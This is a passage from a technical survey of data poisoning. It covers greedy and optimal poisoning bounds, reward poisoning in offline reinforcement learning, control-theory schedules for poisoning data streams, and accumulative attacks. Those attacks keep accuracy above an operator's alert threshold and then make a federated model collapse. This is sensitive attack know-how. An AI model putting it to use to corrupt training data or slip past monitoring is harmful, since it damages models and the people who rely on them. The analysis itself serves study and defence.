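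This makes it possible to measure how wasteful an attack is. In a census dataset with 15,682 training records, the attacker wanted a support vector machine to classify a chosen group of low-income people as high-income. For one group, the attack used 1,866 points, and reaching the same model required at least 1,667. For the other two groups, it used about 15% more than the lower bound. On images of the digits 1 and 7, the attack used 1,737 points for the mildest target, where the lower bound was 874, so either better attacks exist or the bound is loose. The bound also applies only to one particular model, and a different model might misclassify the same people and take fewer points to reach.

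Suya and colleagues compared their incremental attack with the earlier KKT attack, which tries to reproduce the target exactly using copies of only two distinct points. Their attack did much more damage against logistic regression. For one census group, it cut accuracy to 0.5%, while the KKT attack left it at 95.8% with the same number of points. Against support vector machines the two were often close, and the KKT attack did more damage in the hardest digit task, where accuracy was 82.7% compared with 85.9% under the incremental attack. The incremental attack needs a training run for every added point. Adding each point twice roughly halved the time in the digit experiments and lowered the success rate by at most 0.7%.

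### When adding the best point each time falls short

Greedy selection of this kind is not guaranteed to find the best set of a given size. Sato, Aumüller and Matsui (2026), in *Mathematical Foundations of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression over Cumulative Distribution Functions*, measured the shortfall for a learner simple enough to analyse exactly. Some databases use a fitted line to guess where a number, called a key, is in a sorted list, and then search nearby for its actual position. The line approximates the cumulative distribution function of the keys. The attacker inserts a limited number of keys to make the line's mean squared error as large as possible. Each inserted key pushes every larger key up by one place.

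Sato and colleagues proved that a single inserted key does the most damage directly next to an existing key. As the inserted key moves across a gap between existing keys, the error never rises and then falls, so it is highest at one end of the gap. An attacker can therefore find the optimum by checking the ends of every gap.

Repeating this step to make two insertions can miss the best pair. Their example has the keys 2, 11, 13, 19, 32, 36 and 39. The greedy attack inserts 12 and then 10, but the best pair is 37 and 38. Calculating the errors shows that inserting 12 first raises the error from 0.128 to 0.2984, only 0.2% higher than the 0.2977 that inserting 37 would give. After both insertions, the greedy attack reaches an error of 0.560, while 37 and 38 together reach 0.602. Inserting 38 alone would add 0.16 to the error, but inserting it after 37 adds 0.30.

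The greedy attack fails because of these growing returns. Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Some Submodular Data-Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learners*, identified a family of attack problems in which greedy selection does have a theoretical guarantee. In those problems the objective is submodular, meaning that adding an item to a set never helps more than adding it to a smaller set contained in it.

Sato and colleagues also calculated an upper bound on the error any attack can cause. They let the attacker insert duplicates of existing keys and choose insertions after seeing the slope of the line, both of which can only help the attacker. In 3,000 cases with 1,000 keys each, drawn from artificial and real data, the bound was on average 1.03 times the error that the greedy attack achieved, and never more than 1.25 times. In further tests with different numbers of keys, the greedy attack fell to 64%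 of the bound in the worst case, which could mean that the attack was poor or that the bound was loose. With 50 keys and at most five insertions, they could compute the true optimum, and the greedy attack always achieved at least 93.3% of it.

The best attacks usually consisted of a block of keys at each end of the range and one block in between, though some of these blocks could be empty. Searching only for attacks of this shape found the optimum in all 3,000 small cases, although Sato and colleagues constructed examples where this search misses it. On the larger datasets, these attacks caused up to 1.16 times the error of the greedy attack. A fast approximate search for them took about 20 times as long as the greedy attack.

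### Dividing a budget among existing points

An attacker who edits existing data must decide how much to change each item. Many attacks put the same limit on every item, which wastes effort if some items matter more than others. In the five-point regression, an attacker with a squared budget of 5 who changes every label equally can move the slope by only 0.4 instead of 0.5.

In *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Qiu, Zhao and Li (2025) applied this idea to learners that learn how to act from recorded experience. Each recorded step contains a situation, an action, a reward and the next situation. The learner estimates the long-term value of each action. The temporal-difference error δ is the gap between that estimate and the value implied by the recorded reward and the estimate for the next situation.

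The derivation starts from the influence function, which approximates how far the parameters move when one training item receives slightly more weight. It contains the same inverse Hessian as the attacker's gradient. Qiu and colleagues drop this factor as too expensive to compute and assume that the remaining gradient term varies little between items, so that influence is proportional to |δ|. If sᵢ is the size of the change to item i, the attacker's problem becomes

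maximise Σ|δᵢ|sᵢ, subject to Σsᵢ² ≤ B

The solution is sᵢ = |δᵢ|√(B/Σδⱼ²), so the size of each change is proportional to the magnitude of the item's temporal-difference error. The gradient of that error determines the direction of the change.

This allocation is optimal for the simplified problem, but it is doubtful that a rule for weighting items also works for altering them. When the attacker changes a recorded reward, the learner's gradient at that item shifts by an amount that does not depend on the previous error. The five-point regression is an extreme case. Every point lies on the line, so every error is zero and the rule would give no reason to change any label, yet the fifth label has four times the effect of the others.

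The experiments covered four learning algorithms on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker, with seven attack settings for each. The baselines were random noise, gradient-based changes to random items, and a "local greedy" attack that chooses the items with the largest errors but gives each the same limit. These are the scores in the first setting, where lower means a more successful attack:

| Learning algorithm | Clean data | Random noise | Random items | Local greedy | Global budget |
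|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 3,718 | 3,152 | 2,129 | 929 | 681 |
| BCQ | 2,984 | 2,751 | 1,653 | 652 | 522 |
| BEAR | 2,763 | 2,526 | 1,524 | 565 | 411 |
| IQL | 1,779 | 1,746 | 1,587 | 1,291 | 1,197 |

The attack with a global budget did more damage than the local greedy attack in 27 of the 28 comparisons. Qiu and colleagues claim all 28, but in one CQL setting the local attack was stronger, leaving a score of 859 against 924 for the global attack. They do not explain how they matched the two attacks' budgets, so some of the global attack's advantage may come from a larger total perturbation. In three of the IQL settings, changing random items did more damage than changing the items with the largest errors, which is another reason to doubt that an item's error reliably indicates its influence. Qiu and colleagues also name two other simulated tasks and claim that the attack evades detection,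 but they report no figures for the tasks or for detection.

### A case with a guaranteed optimum

Ma and colleagues could compute the optimal attack exactly for a simpler learner of the same type. This learner averages its recorded rewards, estimates how situations follow one another, and then works out the policy, or rule for acting, with the highest long-term reward. The attacker changes the recorded rewards as little as possible while still making the learner adopt a particular policy.

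The attack is hard to optimize because the value of acting now depends on the best action available next, which the learner has to search for. Ma and colleagues remove that search. The attacker already knows which policy he wants, so he can write down the values that would result if the learner always followed it, and require the target action to have a higher value than every alternative. These values are linear in the rewards, so all the constraints are linear. Any cost based on a standard norm is convex, so standard software can find a global optimum. A solution exists for every target policy.

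Ma and colleagues had to require the target action to beat the others by a fixed margin. If any positive amount were enough, there would be no smallest attack, because the attacker could always change the rewards slightly less. In their smallest example there are two situations, staying put earns 1, moving to the other situation earns 0, and each future reward counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before it. The attacker wants the learner always to move. With a margin of 1, the smallest attack swaps the rewards, so that staying earns 0 and moving earns 1, a change of 2 in Euclidean length. With a vanishingly small margin, the attacker could set the reward for moving just above 0.5 and the reward for staying just below it, a change of barely more than 1. The guarantee applies to the problem with the fixed margin.

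Ma and colleagues also show that the attacker can calculate upper and lower bounds on the optimal cost from the clean data, before solving for the attack. The bounds are wide, placing the cost between 0.1 and 3.8 in the two-situation example.

The simulated vehicle's learner fits a quadratic reward function under its own constraints, so the attacker's problem contains a second optimisation that does not reduce to averages. Ma and colleagues therefore replaced the attacker's problem with a stricter, convex one. Software can solve this problem to a global optimum too, but a smaller perturbation may be enough to attack the actual vehicle controller.

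## Poisoning a data stream as a control problem

An attacker on a data stream makes a series of decisions, each of which affects the later ones. Engineers who steer a rocket or regulate a furnace face the same kind of problem and solve it with optimal control, the part of control theory that looks for the best way to steer a system.

### Translating the attack

A control problem has a state, which describes the system at the moment, and a control input, which the controller chooses. The dynamics are the rule that gives the next state from the current state and the input. The controller looks for the inputs with the lowest total of running and terminal costs. Zhu translated poisoning into these terms:

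| Control theory | Attack on a data stream | Attack on a fixed dataset |
|---|---|---|
| State | Current model θₜ | Trained model |
| Control input | Altered item uₜ | Whole poisoned dataset |
| Dynamics | One update of the learner | Complete training run |
| Running cost | Perturbation cost of each item | Distance between poisoned and clean dataset |
| Terminal cost | Attack objective for the final model | Attack objective for the trained model |
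| Number of steps | Many, possibly without end | One |

When the dataset is fixed, the whole training run counts as a single update, so the control problem has one step and is the same as the nested optimisation that Mei and Zhu studied. Zhu warns that control theory may offer few ready-made algorithms for this case, because researchers in the field have mostly studied problems with many steps.

The state must include everything about the past that affects future learning. For plain gradient descent with a constant learning rate, the parameters are enough. In another of Zhu's examples, the learner repeatedly picks one of several options with uncertain rewards, and the state includes how often it has tried each option and the average reward from each so far. For a learner with momentum, which carries part of each update over to the next, the state would also need to include the carried-over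 part.

### Working backwards with a value function

Dynamic programming starts from the last step. Let Vₜ(θ) be the lowest total cost the attacker can still achieve if the model is θ at step t. This is the value function. After the last update it equals the terminal cost, and before that

Vₜ(θ) = minimum over u of [running cost of u + Vₜ₊₁(next model)]

This is a Bellman equation. Once the attacker knows Vₜ₊₁, he can choose the best action at step t by comparing only the actions available then.

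Suppose the one-weight spam filter has a learning rate of 0.5, so a correct spam label moves the weight halfway towards 1 and a false label moves it halfway towards −1. The weight is 1 and two training messages are left. The spammer's message gets through if the final weight is −0.4 or lower. Failure adds a penalty of 10, and each false label adds 3. With one message left and the weight still at 1, a false label would only bring it to 0, so his best choice is to give up, and the value (the lowest penalty he can still achieve) is 10. If the weight is already 0, a false label brings it to −0.5 and he succeeds, so the value is 3. The first false label therefore adds a penalty of 3 and lowers the value from 10 to 3, even though it doesn't get the message through on its own.

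With 20 messages, there are about a million sequences of true and false labels. If the attacker rounds the weight to one of 200 values, dynamic programming needs only 8,000 evaluations, because it checks two options for each value at each step. But the number of states grows exponentially with the number of parameters. A filter with 1,000 word weights, each rounded to one of 10 values, has 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible states.

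### The costate

The other classical method, Pontryagin's principle, follows one path of models through training instead of calculating the value of every possible model. It attaches a vector pₜ, the costate, to each step. Each component of the costate gives the change in the attacker's remaining cost per unit change in one model parameter at that step. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) compares the costate to a Lagrange multiplier, which measures how much the optimal value changes when a constraint is relaxed slightly. Here the constraint is that the model must follow the learner's update rule.

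For a learner that uses gradient descent, the attacker computes the costates backwards from the final model:

p_T = ∇A(θ_T)

pₜ = ∇r(θₜ) + (I − ηHₜ)pₜ₊₁

A is the attack objective for the final model, and r is the part of the objective the attacker counts at step t, which is zero if only the final model matters. Hₜ is the Hessian of the learner's loss at that step, and I is the identity matrix. The factor I − ηHₜ describes how much of a small change to the model remains after the next update.

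If an altered number u in the current item can vary freely, the optimal attack must satisfy

C × (marginal perturbation cost of u) = η mₜᵀpₜ₊₁

where mₜ is the derivative of the learner's gradient with respect to u. On the right is the effect of a small change in u on the next model, multiplied by what that effect is worth to the attacker. The condition therefore requires him to keep altering the item until a further small change would cost exactly as much as it saves later. If a cap stops him earlier, a further change would still be worth its price.

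In the one-weight filter with a learning rate of 0.1, lowering a label by one unit lowers the next weight by 0.1. If the costate after the update is 5, this reduces the attacker's objective by 0.5, so he lowers the label until the marginal penalty for perturbing it reaches 0.5. Every later update shrinks the change in the weight by 10%, regardless of that update's label. If only the final model matters and the costate is 5 at the end, the costate ten steps earlier is 1.74. If the attacker also counts the model's behaviour during training, his objective includes a term for every step, which makes early changes more valuable.

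The back-gradient attack on a fixed dataset adds up an item's effects over all the training steps that use it. On a stream, the attacker can alter the item separately at each step, so he needs to know its effect at each step rather than the total.

Gu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Data Selection via Optimal Control for Language Models*, used Pontryagin's conditions to choose training text that improves a language model. They gave each text a single weight for the whole of training and sought the weights that minimise the model's loss on a set of good examples, summed over all training steps. The conditions favour texts whose gradients align with the costates. Solving them for a large model would take too much computation, so they used a small model and a sample of the text, then trained a scorer to extend the results to the rest. A model with 1.7 billion parameters learned about twice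 as fast on the selected text. Approximate costates can therefore be useful well beyond toy problems, but Gu and colleagues could choose from the entire corpus, and a poisoner usually controls only a small part of it.

### What each method guarantees

Zhang's doctoral thesis, *Adversarial Learning in Sequential Decisionmaking* (2021), compares dynamic programming with Pontryagin's conditions. The dynamic programming equation is necessary and sufficient for an optimum, but it has to hold for every possible state and is usually intractable. Pontryagin's conditions apply only along a path and are easier to solve, but they are only necessary, so a path can satisfy them without being optimal. At an optimum the two methods agree, because the costate is the gradient of the value function along the optimal path.

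Zhang found such a path for an attacker who can supply any items within fixed size limits and wants a learner with squared loss to reach a target model as quickly as possible. From one starting model, two paths satisfied the conditions, and one took about 26% longer. The conditions also simplified the problem. In a continuous-time approximation of training, some optimal path always lies in a single plane, no matter how many parameters the learner has, and the attacker can use the largest permitted label throughout.

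Dynamic programming gives a policy, a rule for choosing the attacker's action in any state, while Pontryagin's principle gives a fixed sequence of actions. Eberhard, Vernade and Muehlebach (2024) note in *A Pontryagin Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* that a fixed sequence can work perfectly when the system is predictable, and is easier to find because it needs one action per step instead of one per state. Training on very large batches is nearly predictable because, as Margiotta and colleagues showed, the randomness of individual items averages out. They solved the attacker's problem in this case for a linear learner. With small batches, there is no straightforward optimal attack even against a linear learner.

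### When the next item is unknown

Zhang and colleagues formulated the attack on an unpredictable stream as a Markov decision process. In such a process, the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state and action. Its parts are:

- The state is the pair (θₜ, zₜ), the current model and the clean item that has just arrived.
- The action is the altered item that the attacker passes to the learner. (In Margiotta and colleagues' label attacks, the action is the single number a, the size of the perturbation.)
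- The learner updates its model in a known way, and the environment then draws the next clean item at random from a distribution P.
- The running cost is λ × attack objective + perturbation cost.

The state includes the incoming item because the attacker sees it before he acts, and because the penalty for an altered item depends on the clean item. He cannot alter earlier items. He looks for a policy, which chooses each replacement based on the current state, because a fixed sequence would prescribe the same replacement at step 50 whatever item arrived.

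The stream has no set end, and Zhang and colleagues multiply the cost t steps ahead by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. The value of a state under a policy is the expected sum of these discounted costs, and it satisfies

V(state) = running cost now + γ × expected V(next state)

Discounting keeps the total cost finite. If the cost at each step is at most K, the total is at most K/(1 − γ), or 100K with the γ of 0.99 used in the paper's experiments. The factor 1/(1 − γ) is called the effective horizon. An attacker would weigh future costs the same way if they expected a 1% chance at every step that the operator would stop the attack, with no costs afterwards.

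### What the attacker loses by not knowing the distribution

To calculate the expected value, the attacker needs P, which he doesn't know. He can estimate it from the items he has seen and compute the best policy for the estimate. Let e be the estimation error, the sum of the absolute differences between the estimated and true probabilities. Zhang and colleagues proved that this policy's expected cost exceeds the true optimum by at most

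γKe / (1 − γ)²

This optimality gap is linear in e, so halving the estimation error halves the bound. If the stream draws from N distinct items and the attacker has seen n draws, then with probability at least 1 − δ the gap is at most

(2γK / (1 − γ)²) × √(ln(2ᴺ⁺¹/δ) / 2n)

The bound shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/2), where n is the number of observations, so the attacker needs four times as many observations to halve it. For continuous data, the rate is slower and depends on the number of features, d. Zhang and colleagues cite a rate of n^(−s/(d+2s)) for the estimation error, where s is a constant. With s = 2 and 30 features, halving the error would take about 130,000 times as many observations.

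The denominator contains 1 − γ twice, for separate reasons. A wrong estimate of the next item's probabilities distorts the attacker's forecast of total future cost, which can be as large as K/(1 − γ). The attacker repeats this mistake at every later step, and adding up the mistakes contributes another factor of 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, the bound is 9,900Ke. The gap can never exceed 100K, the largest possible total cost, so the bound is informative only when e is below about 0.01.

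Even for a stream with only two distinct items, the second formula's bound falls below 100K with 95% confidence only after about 100,000 observations. With 1,000 distinct items and 1,000 observations, the bound is about 117 times the largest possible gap. But in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, attackers with 1,000 advance observations came close to the clairvoyant attack on most datasets, so the bound is much too pessimistic there.

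The result extends the simulation lemma, a standard theorem about planning with an inaccurate model. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes the same dependence on the square of the effective horizon, and *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) calls the original bound "quite loose" and proves the tightest possible version. Part of the looseness comes from counting the attacker's whole remaining future as a possible loss at every step, although he can lose each part of it only once. The proof also allows a single item to change all later costs from zero to the maximum. A learner with a small learning rate changes very little after one item, so the real effect is usually far smaller.

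In the 2020 version, Zhang and colleagues describe the gap as the loss from not knowing the true data sequence. But the theorem only compares the attacker with one who knows P and still doesn't know which items will come, so it doesn't limit the further advantage of knowing the sequence in advance.

### What the control view leaves out

Zhu concedes that a common framework doesn't make these problems easy to solve, because the dynamics of learners are usually complex and highly nonlinear. Even a linear model with squared loss has a nonlinear update:

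θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η(θₜᵀx − y)x

The label y enters this learner's update linearly, but the features x multiply both the parameters and themselves. An attacker who changes only the labels therefore has a much simpler problem, and with a quadratic cost he can calculate the optimal schedule exactly.

Zhu also concedes that a grey-box or black-box attacker doesn't fully know the dynamics. Such an attacker can plan for the worst case or probe the learner to see how it responds. Eberhard and colleagues proved that a method based on costates still converges to a local optimum when its derivatives are somewhat wrong, provided it observes the real system's path. But their method repeats the same episode many times from the same starting point. An attacker on a live stream gets only one run and would have to practise on a copy of the learner.

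Zhu also notes that most of this work is not game-theoretic, because the learner follows its update rule and doesn't respond strategically to the attacker. If the email provider automatically lowers the learning rate after a burst of unusual reports, an attacker who knows the rule can include it in the dynamics. But if the provider chooses a rule because it expects an attack, the attacker's optimum depends on that choice, and the provider also has an optimisation problem. Zhang's thesis describes this as a game in which the learner first chooses a learning strategy and the attacker then responds. Optimal control solves the attacker's problem in this game. For the provider, Zhu suggests the general aim of limiting how far anyone who controls the data can steer the learner.

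## When to spend the budget: early, late or evenly

An attacker on a data stream has to choose a schedule, the sequence of perturbation sizes over the steps of training. A linear learner is simple enough to work out the best schedule exactly. At each step its relative distance d moves a little way towards the attacker's action a:

d(t+1) = (1 − η)d(t) + ηa(t)

The linear learner that Margiotta and colleagues analysed follows this rule when its batches are very large. In the examples below, η is 0.1 and the model starts clean, at d = 0. The numbers for this learner are worked illustrations, not published experimental results.

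When the attacker stops, a is 0 and d shrinks by 10% per step, so about half of any damage is gone after seven steps. Early perturbations lose their effect because each new update partly overwrites the earlier ones.

### When only the final model counts

Suppose training lasts 20 steps, the attacker wants the final model to be at d = 0.5, and his perturbation cost is the sum of the squared actions. Applying the learner's rule 20 times gives

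d(20) = 0.1 × [a(19) + 0.9a(18) + 0.81a(17) + … + 0.9¹⁹a(0)]

The last action has an influence of 0.1 on the final model. The first has an influence of only 0.0135, because each of the 19 later updates removes a tenth of what remains. Going backwards through training, the influence of each action shrinks exactly as the costate does.

When budget use is measured by the sum of squared changes, the attacker does best to make each change proportional to its influence, just as when dividing a shift among the points of a fixed dataset. The schedule that uses the least budget is therefore a(t) = 0.964 × 0.9¹⁹⁻ᵗ, which rises from 0.13 at the first step to 0.96 at the last.

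| Schedule | Actions | Total squared cost | Final d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest | 0.13 rising to 0.96 | 4.82 | 0.50 |
| Constant | 0.57 throughout | 6.48 | 0.50 |
| Cheapest, in reverse order | 0.96 falling to 0.13 | 4.82 | 0.26 |

The constant attack needs 34% more perturbation budget than the most efficient schedule to get the same result. The most efficient schedule uses 89% of its budget in the last ten steps, and halfway through training it has moved the model only to 0.16. Reversing this schedule uses the same budget but does about half the damage.

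The late schedule therefore depends on the attacker correctly predicting when training ends. If the operator stops after 15 steps, the late schedule has moved the model only to 0.29, compared with 0.45 for the constant attack. An attacker who is unsure when training will end thus has a reason to spread the budget more evenly than the formula implies.

An operator can also exploit forgetting by finishing with data he trusts. Suppose actions cannot exceed 1 and the last five of the 20 steps use trusted data. Even an attacker who replaces every label in the first 15 steps ends at d = 0.47, so he can't reach 0.5 whatever his budget. This protection depends on how fast the learner forgets. With η = 0.01, five trusted steps would remove only about 5% of the damage.

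*Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (2023) proposes measuring an attacker's effort by time instead of by the number of poisoned samples, on the grounds that an attacker may be able to add more samples easily but cannot go back and poison last month's data. Its two measures are earliness (how far in advance the attack starts) and duration (how long it lasts). By these measures, a late attack on a forgetful learner takes very little effort.

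### When every step counts

Suppose the operator uses the model while it learns, and the attack continues indefinitely. The attacker's running cost at each step is ½(1 − d)² + ½Ca², with C = 1. In the long run, the attacker does best by holding both a and d at 0.5, but must still choose how to reach those values from a clean start.

Let x be the gap 0.5 − d and v the extra action a − 0.5. The running cost becomes

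0.25 + ½(x + v) + ½x² + ½v²

The first term is the unavoidable long-run cost. The second adds up to 2.5 over the whole attack under any schedule that eventually closes the gap, because at each step x + v is ten times the amount by which the gap shrinks. The attacker can therefore ignore both and minimise the sum of the squares.

For this kind of problem the remaining cost is also a square, ½Px², where P is a constant to be found. The Bellman equation is

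½Px² = minimum over v of [½x² + ½v² + ½P(0.9x − 0.1v)²]

Setting the derivative with respect to v to zero gives v = 0.09Px/(1 + 0.01P). Putting this back into the equation gives 0.01P² + 0.18P − 1 = 0, so P = 4.45 and v = 0.384x. The best rule is

a = 0.5 + 0.384(0.5 − d)

The attacker starts with an action of 0.69 and reduces it towards 0.5 as the model approaches its long-run position. The planned and learned attacks in Zhang and colleagues' experiments also generally made large perturbations early and smaller ones later.

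Using more of the budget early helps the attacker for two reasons. First, the same movement toward the target reduces the squared attack objective more while the model is still far away. Second, if the attack has an end, early actions affect more of the models the attacker counts. If the attack has no end, every action has the same total influence on later models, so only the first reason applies.

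That is why the extra spending at the start is modest, and it gains little. Using 0.5 from the beginning raises the attack's total cost by only 0.10, less than half the long-run cost of a single step.

The schedule changes much more when the attacker knows when the attack will end. If his objective counts exactly 20 models after the clean one, his best perturbations shrink from 0.66 at the first step to 0.07 at the last. The model moves to about 0.36 and then drifts back to 0.28, because he perturbs less in the last few steps, when little time is left to benefit. An attacker who cares only about the final model would perturb the most in those steps.

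### When the attacker strikes at full force or not at all

The schedules are gradual because the cost is squared. If the cost is proportional to the size of the action, the attacker acts up to the cap at the most influential step before moving to the next most influential. An attacker with a fixed dataset would likewise concentrate on the most influential points.

With actions capped at 1, the smallest total that achieves d(20) = 0.5 is 6.6. The attacker leaves the first 13 steps clean, then uses 0.59 at the next step and 1 at each of the last six. A constant attack needs a total of 11.4. An attacker who starts at full force and stops once he has done enough to reach the target needs 15.5.

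If damage at every step counts, the attacker may do best to perturb the data early and then stop. Suppose each unit of d in each of the 20 models adds 1 to the attacker's objective, and each unit of perturbation subtracts 0.5. A unit of perturbation that affects m models then adds 1 − 0.9ᵐ in total, which exceeds 0.5 only if m is at least 7. The attacker therefore uses the maximum perturbation for the first 14 steps and none for the last six.

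On-off schedules are also natural for attackers who pay per altered item or can only flip binary labels.

### When the learner gives all data equal weight

A learner with a constant learning rate always gives more weight to recent data. A learner that averages all the data it has seen uses a rate of 1/t at step t. Its first update is large, but later data dilutes it so that every item has the same weight.

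After 20 steps, each action then has an influence of 1/20 on the final model, so the attacker can reorder his actions without changing the result. If an action's cost is proportional to its size, he can spend his budget at any time. If the cost is the square of the size, he still does best by dividing the budget evenly, with an action of 0.5 at each step and a total cost of 5, but only because one large action costs more than several small ones that add up to the same size.

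If the rate falls faster still, early data has the greater influence:

| Learning rate at step t | Influence of first action on final model | Influence of last action |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 throughout | 0.014 | 0.100 |
| 1/t | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 1/(2t) | 0.125 | 0.025 |

With a learning rate of 1/(2t), the first action has five times as much influence as the last, and later updates are too small to undo the first few. Even an attacker who cares only about the final model should therefore attack early.

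Under the 1/t rate, every action has equal weight in the final model, but timing still matters to an attacker who counts damage at every step. Over 20 models, the first action adds 1 to the first model, ½ to the second, and so on, for a total of about 3.6. The last action affects only the last model and adds 0.05.

The schedules therefore need different assumptions:

| Schedule | Learning rate | End of training |
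|---|---|---|
| Late, for the final model | Constant; a rate of 1/t removes the advantage | The attacker must know it |
| Early, for every model | Constant for the exact rule, but early spending also pays at 1/t | The exact rule assumes it is far off |
| On-off, with proportional cost and a cap | Determines which steps come first | The attacker must know it |
| Any time, for the final model with proportional cost | Exactly 1/t | The attacker need not know it |

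All four also assume a linear learner, where an action has the same influence on later models whatever the attacker did before it, so the attacker can rank the steps in advance. In a neural network, one perturbation can change the effect of the next.

### Which positions attackers chose in simulated streams

Wang and Chaudhuri tested how much timing matters by letting an attacker choose which items in a stream to alter. The attacker can change at most K items, each by any amount within a fixed range, and tries to maximize the learner's mistakes. Because the budget limits the number of changes rather than their squared size, the problem resembles the on-off case.

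Trying every set of K positions would take too long, so Wang and Chaudhuri compared three ways of searching:

- The Incremental attack repeatedly calculates the gradient for every item and adjusts the item with the largest one.
- The Interval attack tries blocks of K consecutive items at different places in the stream and keeps the best block.
- The Teach-and-Reinforce attack alters a run of items at the start, then spaces the rest of its budget evenly over the remaining stream. It tries spending 0, 25, 50 or 75% of the budget on the opening run.

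All three need a smooth objective because a count of mistakes has no useful gradient. Maximising the usual smooth loss can leave the attack stuck at a model that gives every input the same answer. Wang and Chaudhuri therefore reversed the labels of a validation set and had the attacker teach the learner to fit the reversed labels.

The learner was a logistic regression classifier that had already trained on separate clean data. It then received a stream of 400 items from one of four sources: artificial points in two dimensions, images of the digits 1 and 7, images of sandals and boots, and emails. Its learning rate was constant, decayed slowly in proportion to 1/√t, or decayed fast in proportion to 1/t. These are the positions that the first two attacks mostly chose:

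| Learning rate | Attack judged on final model | Attack judged throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | End | Start, or spread out |
| Slow decay | End | Start, or spread out |
| Fast decay | Start | Start |

The spread-out pattern appeared only in the Incremental attack, on the two image datasets. Otherwise, attacks judged throughout concentrated on the start.

The linear learner predicts most of this table. With a constant rate, forgetting makes the end of the stream the best place to damage the final model. If every model counts, early damage has the advantage of lasting longer. The fast-decay case also fits, because the rates in the experiments are 0.25/t for three of the datasets and 0.5/t for the emails, both below the 1/t that gives all data equal weight. At these rates, the first items have the most influence on the final model unless the loss curves steeply.

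When the learning rate decays slowly, the best time to spend the budget depends on how strongly the loss curves. With a rate that starts at 0.1 and falls as 1/√t, poisoning late items does more damage to the linear learner on a stream of 400, but poisoning early items would do more if the curvature were much weaker. The experiments favoured late poisoning, which suggests that the learner's loss curved enough for the forgetting of early items to outweigh the shrinking updates.

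For the final model, Teach-and-Reinforce's best option under constant and slowly decaying learning rates was most often to put none of the budget into the opening run. This doesn't show that an even spread is best, because the method couldn't concentrate the budget at the end. Under fast decay, the best option was most often to put 75% of the budget into the opening run.

The Incremental and Interval attacks generally did the most damage to the final model, while Teach-and-Reinforce was generally best when damage to every model counted. The attacks designed for streams were highly effective on every dataset except the artificial one. They also beat both an attack that ignored the order of the data and simple label flips at the start, at the end or at random positions. The attacker therefore gained from choosing both which items to alter and how to alter them. However, these results come from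 short streams and an attacker who knew every future item.

Learners judged on their final model were easier to damage than learners judged throughout training, and learners were most vulnerable when their learning rate decayed quickly. Wang and Chaudhuri conjecture that in both cases the model depends heavily on a small number of items. They suggest averaging the models from the second half of training, but leave it to others to test this.

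If the operator of the 20-step learner uses the average of the last ten models, the last action has a tenth of its former influence, because it affects only one of them. The most influential action is now the eleventh, near the middle of training. An attacker who knows about the averaging can still reach d = 0.5, but his minimum squared cost rises by 44%, from 4.82 to 6.93. If he doesn't know and follows the old schedule, the averaged model reaches only d = 0.32.

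### A quiet build-up before a sudden collapse

In the linear learner, the attacker can never do much damage in one step, because with actions capped at 1 a single update moves d by at most 0.1, however the attacker prepared the model. *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) showed that preparation can make a large difference to a neural network.

An operator who watches the model's accuracy may stop training if it falls noticeably. An attack that does as much damage as possible at each step causes a gradual decline, which gives the operator time to react. An accumulative attack instead keeps accuracy within a tolerated range during a quiet phase, then delivers a single trigger batch. Unlike a backdoor's trigger, this batch is training data.

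The mechanism follows from the learner's update rule. After a small step on a batch, the loss on separate validation data changes by approximately

−η × (gradient on validation data) · (gradient on batch)

In an ordinary model, the two gradients point in similar directions, so their dot product is positive and training on the trigger batch improves the model. During the quiet phase, the attacker moves the parameters until the dot product is strongly negative. Training on the trigger batch then makes the model much worse, even if the batch is completely clean.

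At each step of the quiet phase, the attacker balances following the gradient of normal training, which preserves accuracy, against making the model more sensitive to the trigger batch. He can't calculate the model's future parameters exactly, so in Pang and colleagues' method he uses the current ones instead. He therefore chooses each step greedily, even though he is preparing for a later trigger.

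The most striking result comes from a simulation of federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model and send in gradients instead of data. A network had trained for 20,000 steps on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The attacker then altered gradients for 1,000 steps while accuracy stayed at about 82%. After that, a single training step on a clean batch, which served as the trigger, cut accuracy from 82.09% to 27.66%. Without the 1,000 steps of preparation, one poisoned batch cut accuracy from 83.38% to 72.07%.

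In a related test, longer preparation did more damage. Accuracy after a clean trigger batch was 84.1% with 50 preparatory steps, 63.0% with 200 and 41.7% with 500. With a poisoned trigger batch, 200 steps lowered accuracy to 34.4%, so poisoning the trigger batch can replace some of the preparatory steps.

These attackers altered gradients directly, which gives them more power than a data poisoner has. When the attacker could change only the training images, by a limited amount per pixel, the sudden drops were much smaller:

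| Trigger batch | Change without build-up | Change after build-up |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | +0.69 points | −3.95 points |
| Pixels altered by up to 8/255 | −1.27 points | −5.26 points |
| Pixels altered by up to 16/255 | −2.53 points | −8.92 points |
| Pixels altered by up to 0.1 | −2.86 points | −11.04 points |

The pixel values run from 0 to 1. For the three poisoned batches, the attacker kept adjusting the trigger during the build-up. The build-up lowered accuracy by two or three points, so it was "quiet" only in the sense that the decline stayed below the operator's threshold. *Exploring Model Dynamics for Accumulative Poisoning Discovery* (2023) also describes the tolerated range as heuristic. A tighter threshold would leave the attacker less room to prepare.

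Pang and colleagues obtained a slightly larger drop, 11.99 points, by also raising the learner's momentum during the build-up, but an attacker who controls only the data can't change that setting.

The attack also shows why a limit on each step can favour preparation over a single strike. Some operators clip gradients, shrinking any that exceed a fixed length. In the federated simulation, one very large poisoned gradient reduced accuracy to 10.18%, about the level of random guessing, but clipping to a length of 1 kept accuracy at 83.14%. Under the same limit, a clean trigger after a build-up still reduced accuracy to between 61.87% and 74.00%, depending on the strength of the attack. Tightening the limit to 0.1 kept accuracy between 76.55% and 82.72%, but clipping also slows normal learning.

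The attacker on a linear learner waits because later updates would erase his work, whereas the accumulative attacker does much of his work early and delays the visible damage so that the operator has no time to respond. The accumulative attacker also needs to know more, because his calculation uses the trigger batch from the start of the build-up. He must be able to supply that batch himself or predict which data the learner will receive.

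### Timing in language models

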